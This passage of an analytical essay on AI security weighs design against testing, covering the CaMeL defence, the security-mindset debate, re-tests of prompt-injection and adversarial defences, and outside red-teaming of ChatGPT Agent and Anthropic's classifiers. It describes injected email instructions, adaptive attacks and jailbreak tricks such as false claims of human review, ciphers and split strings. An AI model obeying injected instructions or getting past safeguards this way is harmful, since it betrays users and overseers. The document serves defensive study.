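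Testing is a poor substitute for a better design, even when it reveals the flaw. A tester may well get the assistant to forward an invoice. The company can then block the wording that worked, but another wording may succeed because the model that reads strangers' mail can still send replies. In *Getting Past the Bug Parade*, McGraw credits code-scanning tools with impressive progress against bugs and argues that companies should now look for design flaws through threat modelling and analysis of the architecture.

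Other practitioners thought McGraw drew the line too sharply. His colleague John Steven wrote on the Secure Coding mailing list in 2006 that design shades gradually into code, and that the methods for examining them overlap. McGraw concedes in his own slides that defects never divide very cleanly into two groups. The figure of one half is also suspiciously round. BetaNews' *The top 10 security software design flaws and how to avoid them* reported that when McGraw repeated it to promote a new centre for secure design, he called the centre a chance to "gather real data".

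The fourth premise is that design flaws are the most serious, which even an accurate count would not show. The premise is plausible for prompt injection. NIST, OpenAI, and Shi and colleagues all expect some attacks to keep getting through, so the damage depends largely on what the designers have allowed the agent to do.

There is good evidence for the other part of the premise, that only builders can change the design. When CAISI reported two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute's reports led to repairs ranging from product changes to retrained classifiers. The outsiders found these flaws but could not have repaired them, because they did not control the product.

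### CaMeL and the email assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, shows what a change of design can achieve. It limits what an agent can do with any text from an untrusted source, rather than training the model to resist malicious text. Tallam and Miller describe how it works, and the email assistant can serve as an example.

Suppose the user types, "Find the total on the caterer's latest invoice and send it to Priya." CaMeL gives this request to a privileged model, which does not read the caterer's email. The privileged model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract the total, send the total to Priya. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. It fetches the email and passes it to a second, quarantined model, which must return its answer in a fixed format, such as an amount in pounds.

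The software attaches labels, called capabilities, to the amount to record where it came from and who may receive it. Before sending anything, the software checks these labels against a written rule for the function that sends mail.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices to a stranger, the privileged model never receives it, so the plan stays the same. The quarantined model does receive it and may be manipulated by it, but can return only an amount. The attacker might cause Priya to receive the wrong total, which could matter to the accounts department, but the invoices would not be forwarded.

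CaMeL also blocks legitimate work. By default it refuses any action that uses untrusted data, even indirectly. Under this rule as Tallam and Miller describe it, the assistant could not send Priya the total, because the total came from an outsider's email. An agent using CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller blame many of the failures on the rule's treatment of all outside data as equally risky. They don't report how many tasks the same agent completed without CaMeL, so we can't tell how many of the failures CaMeL caused. Some of those tasks may have been too hard for the model anyway.

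Using two models also roughly doubles the number of calls. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds, based on the speed of GPT-4, now an old model. Someone also has to write and maintain a rule for every function the agent can use. Tallam and Miller suggest relaxing the rules for harmless actions, such as listing calendar events, and requiring strong approval for irreversible ones, such as sending mail. Both work for a security company, and they give no AgentDojo results for their version.

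CaMeL also does not stop some attacks. It treats the user's request as safe. It does not check what the assistant tells the user, so a summary could repeat an attacker's instruction and the user might follow it. A plan can also leak a secret without sending it. If the number of times the agent contacts a website depends on a confidential figure, the website's owner can learn about the figure by counting the visits.

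CaMeL supports the view that design matters more than the first premise suggests. It treats the model as a black box, so the people who install it don't need to know how the model was trained. They do need to know what each function does, which data is private and how many refusals users will tolerate. A security specialist could write most of the rules, because the rules draw on long-established ideas about access control. But the specialist would have to ask the business whether Priya may receive a caterer's total without further approval.

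### The dispute over the security mindset

A builder can adopt CaMeL only after recognising that the existing design is dangerous. Security writers call the habit of noticing such dangers the "security mindset", and they disagree about who can learn it.

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) uses a toy ant farm to illustrate how security professionals think. The box contained no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to send them to. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He suspects that this way of thinking is much harder to teach than a technical subject such as cryptography. Even so, he welcomed a university course that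 tried to teach it, and expected future systems to be much more secure if designers learned it.

Some readers objected in the comments that good engineers already think about failure. Another reader replied that engineers mostly plan for hazards like floods and lightning, whereas an attacker looks for a building's weakest point. The model builders who were wrong about where an attacker would be are an example of this.

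Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divided the skill in two in a pair of fictional dialogues. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security expert named Coral explains the difference using a file of passwords. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines a thief, so he encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere. Someone with the deeper skill notices that the computer can still recover the passwords, and that a thief might trick it into doing so. She stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check but cannot turn back into the original. The system then no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

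CaMeL resembles the hash in that its protection does not depend on the quarantined model spotting a malicious email. The warning added to Gemini's input is closer to hiding the key. It may be well worth having, but a 6.2% attack success rate is high when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

In the second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), an investor named Amber wants to give a novel drone company an adviser who will tell its builders how to make the product secure. Coral says this cannot work, because an adviser has to win an argument every time security would slow the project down, and will soon run out of influence. Managers who lack security skill are also bad at recognising it in others, so they may hire someone who only sounds convincing. For a project as hard as a new secure operating system, Coral wants three experienced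 professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

The dialogues are fiction, and Yudkowsky offers no data for Coral's more extreme claims, such as that people without the mindset always fail to secure a complex system. Microsoft's halt to new development in 2002 suggests that a late start is not hopeless, but Coral thinks an outside adviser could never get a company to make that sort of decision.

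Yudkowsky believes that people who train AI systems need the security mindset to give those systems the right goals. Quintin Pope disputed this in 2023 in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He sees no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which approaches to that problem will succeed. A training process has no intentions, unlike an attacker who studies a defence to find a way around it. Pope doubts that the mindset helps with training an AI system to have good goals, and thinks it would be a terrible way to raise children. He accepts that it would be appropriate for dealing with a system that had already acquired bad goals.

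Coral partly answers Pope's objection in the first dialogue, where she says that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. Training searches for a model that scores well, and it may find one that scores well for a reason nobody intended. People still dispute whether this search is enough like an attacker to call for the same habits. The email assistant's builders need those habits either way, because real people will send it malicious mail. Pope's objection matters if someone uses Yudkowsky's dialogues to argue that everyone who trains a model needs to think like a security professional.

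### A builder beside a specialist

Yudkowsky does not ask every programmer to have the deeper skill. His character Coral says that would be unreasonable, even for programmers who can imagine an attacker. She wants them to learn the standard solutions, ask a professional to check their reasoning, and listen to what the professional says. Her three experts have to be inside the project and have authority over it, but the other builders don't need to become security experts.

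The fourth premise also doesn't establish the conclusion. If the most serious flaws are design choices that only builders can change, someone with security skill has to influence those choices while the builders are making them, but that person could be a colleague who works alongside them. For example, a security specialist can explain to a builder why it is dangerous for one model to both read strangers' mail and send replies. The builder can then separate the two jobs, even without being able to invent an attack.

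Dividing the work may even have an advantage. Emmett Shear, a programmer who was in charge of security at the company he had founded, commented under Schneier's essay that he could not build things and think about breaking them on the same day. That is one person's experience, but a company that expects every builder to do both should consider that many may do one badly.

The arrangement fails if the builder never asks for help. A model builder who believes that attackers must first break into the company's servers will see no reason to consult anyone about an assistant that reads email. Builders therefore need to know enough about security to recognise when a decision affects it, even if they leave the solution to someone else.

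No study has compared trained builders with untrained builders who work beside a specialist on the same product. The difference would probably be small for major decisions, such as whether the assistant may send mail without approval, because a team is likely to discuss those with the specialist. It could be much larger for minor conveniences that a builder adds alone. In EchoLeak, the confidential text left through a chat window that loaded images automatically, a feature few builders would think to discuss with a specialist.

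## Why builders miss flaws in their own defences

A model builder who has consulted a specialist and added a defence still has to find out whether it works. Suppose the team behind the email assistant writes a filter that blocks any message telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions. The team tries the filter on fifty such messages, and it catches them all. But because the builders know how the filter works, they tested it on the attack they had in mind when they wrote it, and an attacker who has never heard of the filter may well send something else.

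### An old rule in cryptography

Cryptographers noticed this problem long ago. In 1864 Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, wrote that everyone who takes up ciphers feels sure they can construct one that nobody else can solve. *Schneier's Law* gives the modern version, that anyone, whatever their skill, can create an algorithm they cannot break themselves. Schneier objects when people treat that failure as evidence that nobody else can break it. He considers years of analysis by the best cryptographers the only good evidence. He later extended the rule from ciphers to security systems in general.

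In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client who wanted to design his own cipher but had never analysed anyone else's. He called himself a designer, not an analyst. Schneier's firm, Counterpane, broke the cipher in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke it again in two days.

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Designs tend to leak, and a key is easier to change than a design. The email filter fails this standard if anyone who knows which phrases it blocks can get past it by rewording the message. A fair test therefore lets the attacker see the design. Together with Schneier's rule, this suggests that the best tester knows the design thoroughly but did not create it.

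### Re-tests of image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Machine-learning researchers have several times re-tested published defences by attacking them again. The early re-tests covered evasion attacks on image classifiers, which used pictures altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting pictures altered to fool a model, and evaded all of them. The methods came from the first seven papers to propose any. One detector caught 98.5% of the altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to evade that detector too, every attempt succeeded, and the pictures needed only about 10% more alteration. Six of the ten methods performed much worse than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that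 was not designed to evade them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. The designers had argued that their defences would resist an attacker with white-box access, but six failed completely and one failed partly.

An attacker usually alters a picture in small steps, calculating at each step which change to the pixels would most increase the model's error. All seven defences interfered with that calculation, some by accident, so the standard attack failed even though many pictures that would fool the model still existed. The designers saw it fail and concluded that the model was robust.

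In one case, the designers considered the right attack and ruled it out. Their defence resized each picture by a random amount and added random padding before the model saw it. They tested it with attacks prepared for a small, fixed set of these variations, and the model still classified 32.8% of the pictures correctly against the strongest attack. They dismissed an attack that covered many more variations as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell to zero. The designers had built the defence on the belief that randomness would defeat an attacker, and they relied on the same belief when choosing which attacks to try.

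Another team changed the way its model represented the brightness of each pixel. The standard attack no longer worked on this representation, so the team invented one that did, trained the model to resist it, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%. The same kind of training without the new representation kept accuracy at about 50%, so the representation had made the model easier to attack. The team missed this because it had trained and tested the model with an attack that was too weak.

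However, designers can test their own work well. Both defences that held came from teams that had attacked their own models properly before publishing. As a result, one team reported only 16% accuracy, which must have looked poor beside its competitors' claims.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost nobody who proposed a defence in 2017 used adaptive attacks to test it, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. They selected 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all 13, even though almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Many designers had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to a different defence, without working out what to change for their own.

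Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, so the designers already had the tools they needed. The re-testers differed from the designers in reading each paper and its source code for reasons the defence might fail, trying an attack, and revising it when it did not work. They offered their evidence to all 13 design teams. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked and one did not reply to the first message, so there is little sign that anyone had hidden a weakness.

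Even an honest designer has a reason to stop testing their own defence too early. If an attack fails, the work is finished and they can release the paper or product, but if it succeeds, they face weeks of repairs. Someone who set out to break the defence has a reason to try another attack when one fails.

The re-tests are also some evidence against the claim that builders can't hand over what they know, since Tramèr and colleagues learned enough from papers and code to break every defence they chose. But these defences were self-contained research projects, and every team had published its code or supplied it on request. A company's product is larger, changes more often and rarely comes with such a complete description.

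### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection, many went back to testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published by USENIX Security in 2026) re-tested 12 defences for language models. For most of them, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

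The researchers followed Kerckhoffs in assuming that an attacker knows the design, and they gave their attacks a lot of computing power. They chose defences that work in different ways and picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. For seven of the 12 defences, the table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with an automated search that revised its attempts up to 800 times. All seven comparisons used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

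| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | A second model screens the text | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial screening service | 28% | 90% | 59% |
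| Protect AI | A second model screens the text | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | A second model screens the text | 0% | 71% | 39% |

A team that had tried only the fixed attack would have given PIGuard and MELON perfect scores. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack better than the others, but the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it as with no defence. When the adaptive attack succeeded against these defences, it typically needed only 14 to 46 attempts.

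Tests on MELON show roughly how much it helps an attacker to know a defence's design. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker was told nothing about the defence. When the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and implementation, the figure rose to 95%. An attacker could get that knowledge by reading about the design.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants did not know which defences they might face, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Together they succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the automated search had also attempted, compared with 69% for the search. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so a company that hires one talented tester shouldn't expect the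 results of a crowd.

A defence that fails by this standard can still be worth having. MELON reduced the share of successful contest entries from 11.1% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode. An attacker who can send only a few emails might give up. But with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%.

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had seen the same pattern in agent-hijacking tests it published in January 2025. New attacks devised for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the attackers' success rate on office tasks from 11% to 81%, even though the model had resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The new attacks also worked in simulations of travel booking, banking and workplace chat, which they weren't designed for. So an attacker may not need to know much about the product that uses the model.

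CAISI compared its attacks with those supplied with AgentDojo, not with any that Anthropic's staff had tried. The result is strong evidence against relying on a fixed set of tests, but weak evidence that Anthropic's testers had missed something. AgentDojo had faults, and CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending it. People who write tests also have particular attacks in mind.

Some designers now limit their claims accordingly. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection and reports an adaptive attack on it that failed. A designer keen to publish could easily have reported this as a success, but the attacking program had received no signal that would let it tell a better attempt from a worse one. *RAISED* therefore claims robustness only against fixed attacks and warns that a failed attack run is not evidence of broader robustness.

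### Which defences get re-tested

The re-testers weakened 42 of the 44 defences covered in the four papers, or about 95%. That rate doesn't necessarily apply to defences in use, because most of the 44 were academic proposals, often with bold claims, and the re-testers chose which ones to attack. Defences that held are also probably missing from the record, since researchers who fail to break a defence have much less to publish than those who succeed.

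Two of the papers guarded against part of this problem. Carlini and Wagner selected the first papers to appear on their subject. Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence for each distinct idea and reported every result, including those that were similar. Neither precaution covers the defences that companies keep private.

The re-testers also left out some promising defences. Athalye and colleagues excluded two that came with mathematical proofs. Nasr and colleagues skipped CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan in advance, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. That is a sound technical reason, but five of the team, including Carlini and Tramèr, had also helped design CaMeL, so it would be better if other people tested it. Nasr and colleagues suggest using tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads.

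Researchers have re-tested a few defences that act outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attacked Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against written rules. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, at 2.6%. They used one small model and one handmade attack, and don't claim the result is conclusive. They also report that an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with CaMeL, another defence, and 84% without it.

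*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test, in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter might not help the email assistant as much, because a program can search for a known secret more easily than it can recognise a harmful email.

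Among the image defences, training a model on strong attacks has continued to hold up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this method works poorly for large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Some defences do survive, usually with drawbacks, but until someone else has attacked a defence, its designers' own test is a poor guide to whether it will survive.

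### Independence from the design and from the company

Nasr and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the products they broke, Model Armor, belongs to Google. The Google employees were independent of Model Armor's design but not of the company that sells it, so these re-tests don't show that companies need outside firms. The test was not purely in-house, though, because they had co-authors from elsewhere.

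Some members of the team already knew the defences they were attacking. Chawin Sitawarin had helped to design StruQ, one of the 12, and Sander Schulhoff had written the work on Prompt Sandwiching that the paper cites. The attacks beat both defences. Evidently, people can help to break their own designs when they join a group that has set out to do so.

Skill at attacking doesn't seem to be enough without that change of role. David Wagner co-wrote the re-tests of 2017 and 2018, so few people had more experience of finding weaknesses in other people's defences. He later helped to design StruQ and another of the 12, MetaSecAlign. The MetaSecAlign paper reported that a fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. One person's experience proves little, and the later team had more people and a lot of computing power. Still, Schneier's rule would predict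 this result, since it applies to the best cryptographers too.

Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these influences, which would give a defence's designers and equally skilled strangers the same time and computers to break it. The re-testers were usually all three of independent of the design, highly skilled and determined to succeed. Nasr and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it by hand, because the designer is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. The advice is reasonable, since designers know where they took shortcuts and can catch flaws early, but someone else should still attack the result.

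A company might get all this from its own staff by keeping a team of attackers separate from the people who design the defences, and some recent evidence supports this. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, set groups of AI agents to search for new attacks and share notes as they went. They report that a sufficiently capable attacker could still reliably make their own company's models follow planted instructions.

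Kurakin and colleagues' test was artificial in some ways. They switched off the protections that surround Gemini in Google's products, and most of the planted instructions asked for something harmless but irrelevant. The attackers also weren't fully separate from the defenders, because four of them had worked on Google's earlier paper on defending Gemini. They published the unwelcome result anyway. Being assigned to attack may have mattered more than their place in the organisation, since a paper about a new attack succeeds when the attack works.

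An in-house team can also attack the email filter again after every change, and can ask the builders what they changed. Athalye and colleagues point out that when designers change a defence, an adaptive attack has to take account of the new version. Schneier's client, for example, needed a second analysis as soon as he had repaired his cipher.

Several things could weaken the independence of a separate attack team. If it works from the builders' threat model, it will miss whatever they left out. It also loses some independence each time it recommends a repair, because its next test partly tests its own advice. And if the manager responsible for the launch decides when testing stops, the team will stop for the same reason a designer would. A company with six engineers may have no separate team, and the best available tester may be a colleague who works on another product and has never attacked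 a system.

A contracted firm can also lose its independence from the design. If the company hires the firm to test the email filter that the firm advised it to build, the testers are checking their own firm's idea.

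## What outside testers have found, and how much access they needed

In July 2025 a team from CAISI, a US government institute, attacked ChatGPT Agent, which it had played no part in designing. The agent could browse the web, run code and act on sites where its user had logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two conventional software vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, these could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

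CAISI's testers at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, because the product's other security measures seemed to prevent it. On further analysis, they found they could get past those measures by adding agent hijacking to the attack. The combined attack worked about half the time.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers. The article relies on OpenAI's post for its account of the test, and the post attributes the misjudgement to CAISI, so the reporter probably misread it. That makes the article weak evidence that builders trust their own defences too much. If OpenAI's version is right, the outsiders made the mistake and then corrected it themselves.

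The case is good evidence for teams that combine expertise in conventional software security and prompt injection. A tester who knew only conventional software might have filed both flaws as harmless, and one who knew only prompt injection would probably not have found them. CAISI's team had expertise in both, and it also used ChatGPT Agent to help with the search. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* includes weak authentication and faulty memory management among the risks that agents share with other software, so other agents could be vulnerable to similar combined attacks. The case doesn't show that the testers had to be outsiders, though, because a company could assemble such a team from its own staff, as NVIDIA does.

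CAISI's testers were not the first outsiders to examine the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that several cybersecurity organisations had tried prompt injections on it while OpenAI's own staff did the same, concentrating on ways to steal data. OpenAI calls the two vulnerabilities CAISI found novel, so presumably none of those testers had reported them. Perhaps they weren't asked to look for conventional software flaws. OpenAI keeps the details of that testing private to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether the earlier testers looked in the right place and missed the flaws or never looked there.

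CAISI had early access to the agent, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI made the repair within one business day of the report. Microsoft took about four months to deploy its full fix for EchoLeak. How quickly a company repairs a flaw found by outsiders therefore depends on the company and the product.

### The UK institute and OpenAI's biological safeguards

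From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. The testers played the role of malicious users and looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards on many forbidden requests.

ChatGPT Agent had several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a second model reasoned about whether the answer was safe to show the user. OpenAI also scanned conversations for suspicious users and banned their accounts. A tester with only ordinary user access who gets a refusal can't easily tell which layer caused it.

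AISI's testers could tell because they had access to the second model's reasoning, as well as the prototypes, internal policy guidance and less guarded models from OpenAI. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so the testers could examine one part at a time, and stopped its enforcement system from banning them. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again.

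This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI's engineers changed the product, corrected the way it enforced its policies, and trained some classifiers further. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration, where harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Better training for the monitoring model would not have fixed these flaws, because the content never reached it. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found to measure and improve its monitors.

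AISI was one of several outside groups that tested the agent's biological safeguards before release, and their access differed.

| Testers | Access | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | The product's web interface, before release | 179 submissions | 16 submissions above OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | Not stated | 40 hours over two weeks | Three flaws that got past some layers but not all |
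| UK AISI | Early versions, policy text and the monitors' reasoning | Four rounds of attack and repair | Seven universal attacks |

The groups differed in more than their access, so deeper access may not be why some found more serious problems. AISI had more time than FAR.AI and began with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, which may have been easier to beat. The 16 experts were asked to extract dangerous biological information. OpenAI reviewed their highest-scoring submissions and decided that some contained only permitted material and some needed a patch, but it didn't say how many fell into each group.

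FAR.AI's work shows that a short engagement can produce criticism of a system's design as well as a list of successful attacks. FAR.AI pointed out that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated the monitoring might defeat much of the system. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

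Extra access also affects how to interpret a successful attack. OpenAI reports that, towards the end of the project, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and set off a large number of moderation flags while developing it. AISI could continue because OpenAI had disabled the bans, whereas a criminal would probably have lost the account before finding the attack. OpenAI tested its enforcement separately by sending two days of red-teamers' conversations through the usual process, and its staff banned every tester who had been active. The seven universal attacks were real weaknesses, but their number is little evidence of how easily an ordinary user could have found one.

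OpenAI patched all seven. It still acknowledged, when it released the agent, that someone might discover an unknown universal jailbreak later.

### What Anthropic showed its testers

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for attempts to obtain dangerous information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the weaknesses they found in versions protecting models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Some were very simple. For example, a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers entirely. Other attacks disguised requests with ciphers or split a harmful string into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became universal.

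Anthropic patched the vulnerability that involved false claims of human review. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that encoded a harmful conversation in a way the usual detection methods missed. Anthropic decided to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks rather than block only that encoding. The two fixes illustrate McGraw's distinction between bugs and design flaws.

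Anthropic says deeper access helped the testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. It gave them models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as they added each layer. It also gave them the classifiers' scores in real time, so when two requests were blocked, a tester could see if one had come much closer to getting through and work on that one.

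The testers also received the safeguards' architecture, details of the content policy and a record of known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says saved them from searching blindly. But a tester who starts from the company's list of weaknesses may spend most of the time on those weaknesses or similar ones, and the earlier re-tests of published defences suggest that designers often consider too narrow a range of attacks. A company could reduce this risk by asking some testers to begin without the documents.

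Anthropic found that outsiders who worked with the system over a sustained period built up expertise in it and uncovered more complex flaws than they would have in a single evaluation. The company and the institutes communicated daily during critical phases. A small company may not have enough engineers to give outsiders that much attention.

Anthropic does not say how many vulnerabilities the testers found or report results from testers with less access, so its lessons are the judgement of people who took part. The lessons are plausible, and OpenAI drew similar ones, but both companies had chosen to give this access and had an interest in showing it was worthwhile.

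### Contests and bug bounties

A company can also open its system to many people and give each of them much less help. The Gray Swan contest took this approach with agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants hijacked every model at least once, but they made 250,000 attempts, an average of roughly 19,000 per model. Almost any defence that depends on a model's judgement might fail once in that many attempts.

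The differences between the models are more useful. CAISI reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply, and that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. A company choosing a model for the email assistant therefore can't judge security by general ability. It could learn more from a contest in which the same crowd attacked every candidate. A developer's own staff can rarely arrange such a contest for competitors' products.

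Researchers then tried the successful attacks on other models and in other scenarios. Some families of attack worked widely, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A strong model's good score against attacks developed on a weak one may therefore be little evidence that it is secure. Because some attacks work across models and scenarios, an outsider may also be able to attack the email assistant successfully without having studied it.

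*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, by the company's estimate. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

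The revised version may have been easier to beat because it refused fewer harmless requests, and the second group was larger. Even so, treating the first 3,000 hours as proof of security would have been overconfident. Total hours also overstate how thoroughly a crowd has tested a system if most participants try the same well-known tricks.

Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary because bounties bring in varied reports from many people, while specialist teams can find subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge. The institutes did report several universal jailbreaks, but they attacked different versions of the classifiers and had far more help than the bounty hunters. We therefore can't infer from their success how the bounty hunters would have done with the same scores and documents.

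Some bounties also restrict who can take part and what they can report. OpenAI admitted researchers to its bounty for biological jailbreaks on ChatGPT Agent only by invitation or application, and asked them to complete a series of steps with a single jailbreak strategy. Anyone who found a different kind of serious flaw would have had to report it elsewhere.

### How much access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot examine an AI system thoroughly. With "white-box" access to a model's inner workings, such as its weights and the signals that pass through it while it runs, testers can calculate stronger attacks, study how the model reaches an answer and retrain it to see what it is capable of. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents,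 code, training data and internal test results.

By these definitions, most of the extra material that OpenAI and Anthropic say they gave the institutes was outside-the-box. The institutes learned about safeguard designs and policies, and saw some internal reasoning and scores, but neither company says it shared the models' weights. An outside team can therefore find serious flaws without access to the weights, though these projects don't show whether that access would have revealed more.

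The earlier experiments suggest that extra access helps an attacker but isn't essential. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on the defence MELON worked more often when the attacker knew its design, but they usually worked even when the attacker didn't. The most successful attack on Gemini used only the model's final output. An outsider with little access may therefore be able to prove that a system is insecure.

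It takes much more to give a customer confidence that a system is secure than to show that an attack is possible. If black-box testers fail to hijack the email assistant, it may be well protected, or the testers may have been unlucky or unskilled. Testers who can read the code can check whether the model that reads strangers' mail is able to send replies. If it isn't, they have a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on how many attacks they tried. Access therefore matters more for an audit than for demonstrating an attack.

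The company behind the assistant probably can't share the weights of a model it rents, but it can share its own code, its permission rules, the instructions it gives the model and its records of past failures. For many of the flaws described so far, these are more useful to testers than the weights. EchoLeak, for example, depended on which sites a chat window could load images from, and testers couldn't find that rule by examining the model's weights.

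Access also creates risk, because a tester who has a company's weights or a list of its unrepaired flaws could leak them. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal precautions against such leaks. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had and what methods they used.

### Accounts written by the tested companies

Almost everything known about the institutes' findings at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the two companies. The US government's statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for the security improvements. The British statement, AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, also refers readers to them. It confirms that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped the testers, but describes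 no vulnerability.

The companies could decide which findings to publish and how to describe them. They preferred flaws they had already fixed, which is reasonable because publishing an open flaw would help attackers. But this means the published cases can't show how often companies ignore or fail to fix what outsiders report.

OpenAI admitted that the attack on its released agent worked half the time, and Anthropic admitted that one jailbreak had made it restructure its safeguards. These details are credible because they are awkward for the companies, which did not have to disclose them. They are good evidence that the testing was more than a formality, but much weaker evidence that it was thorough.

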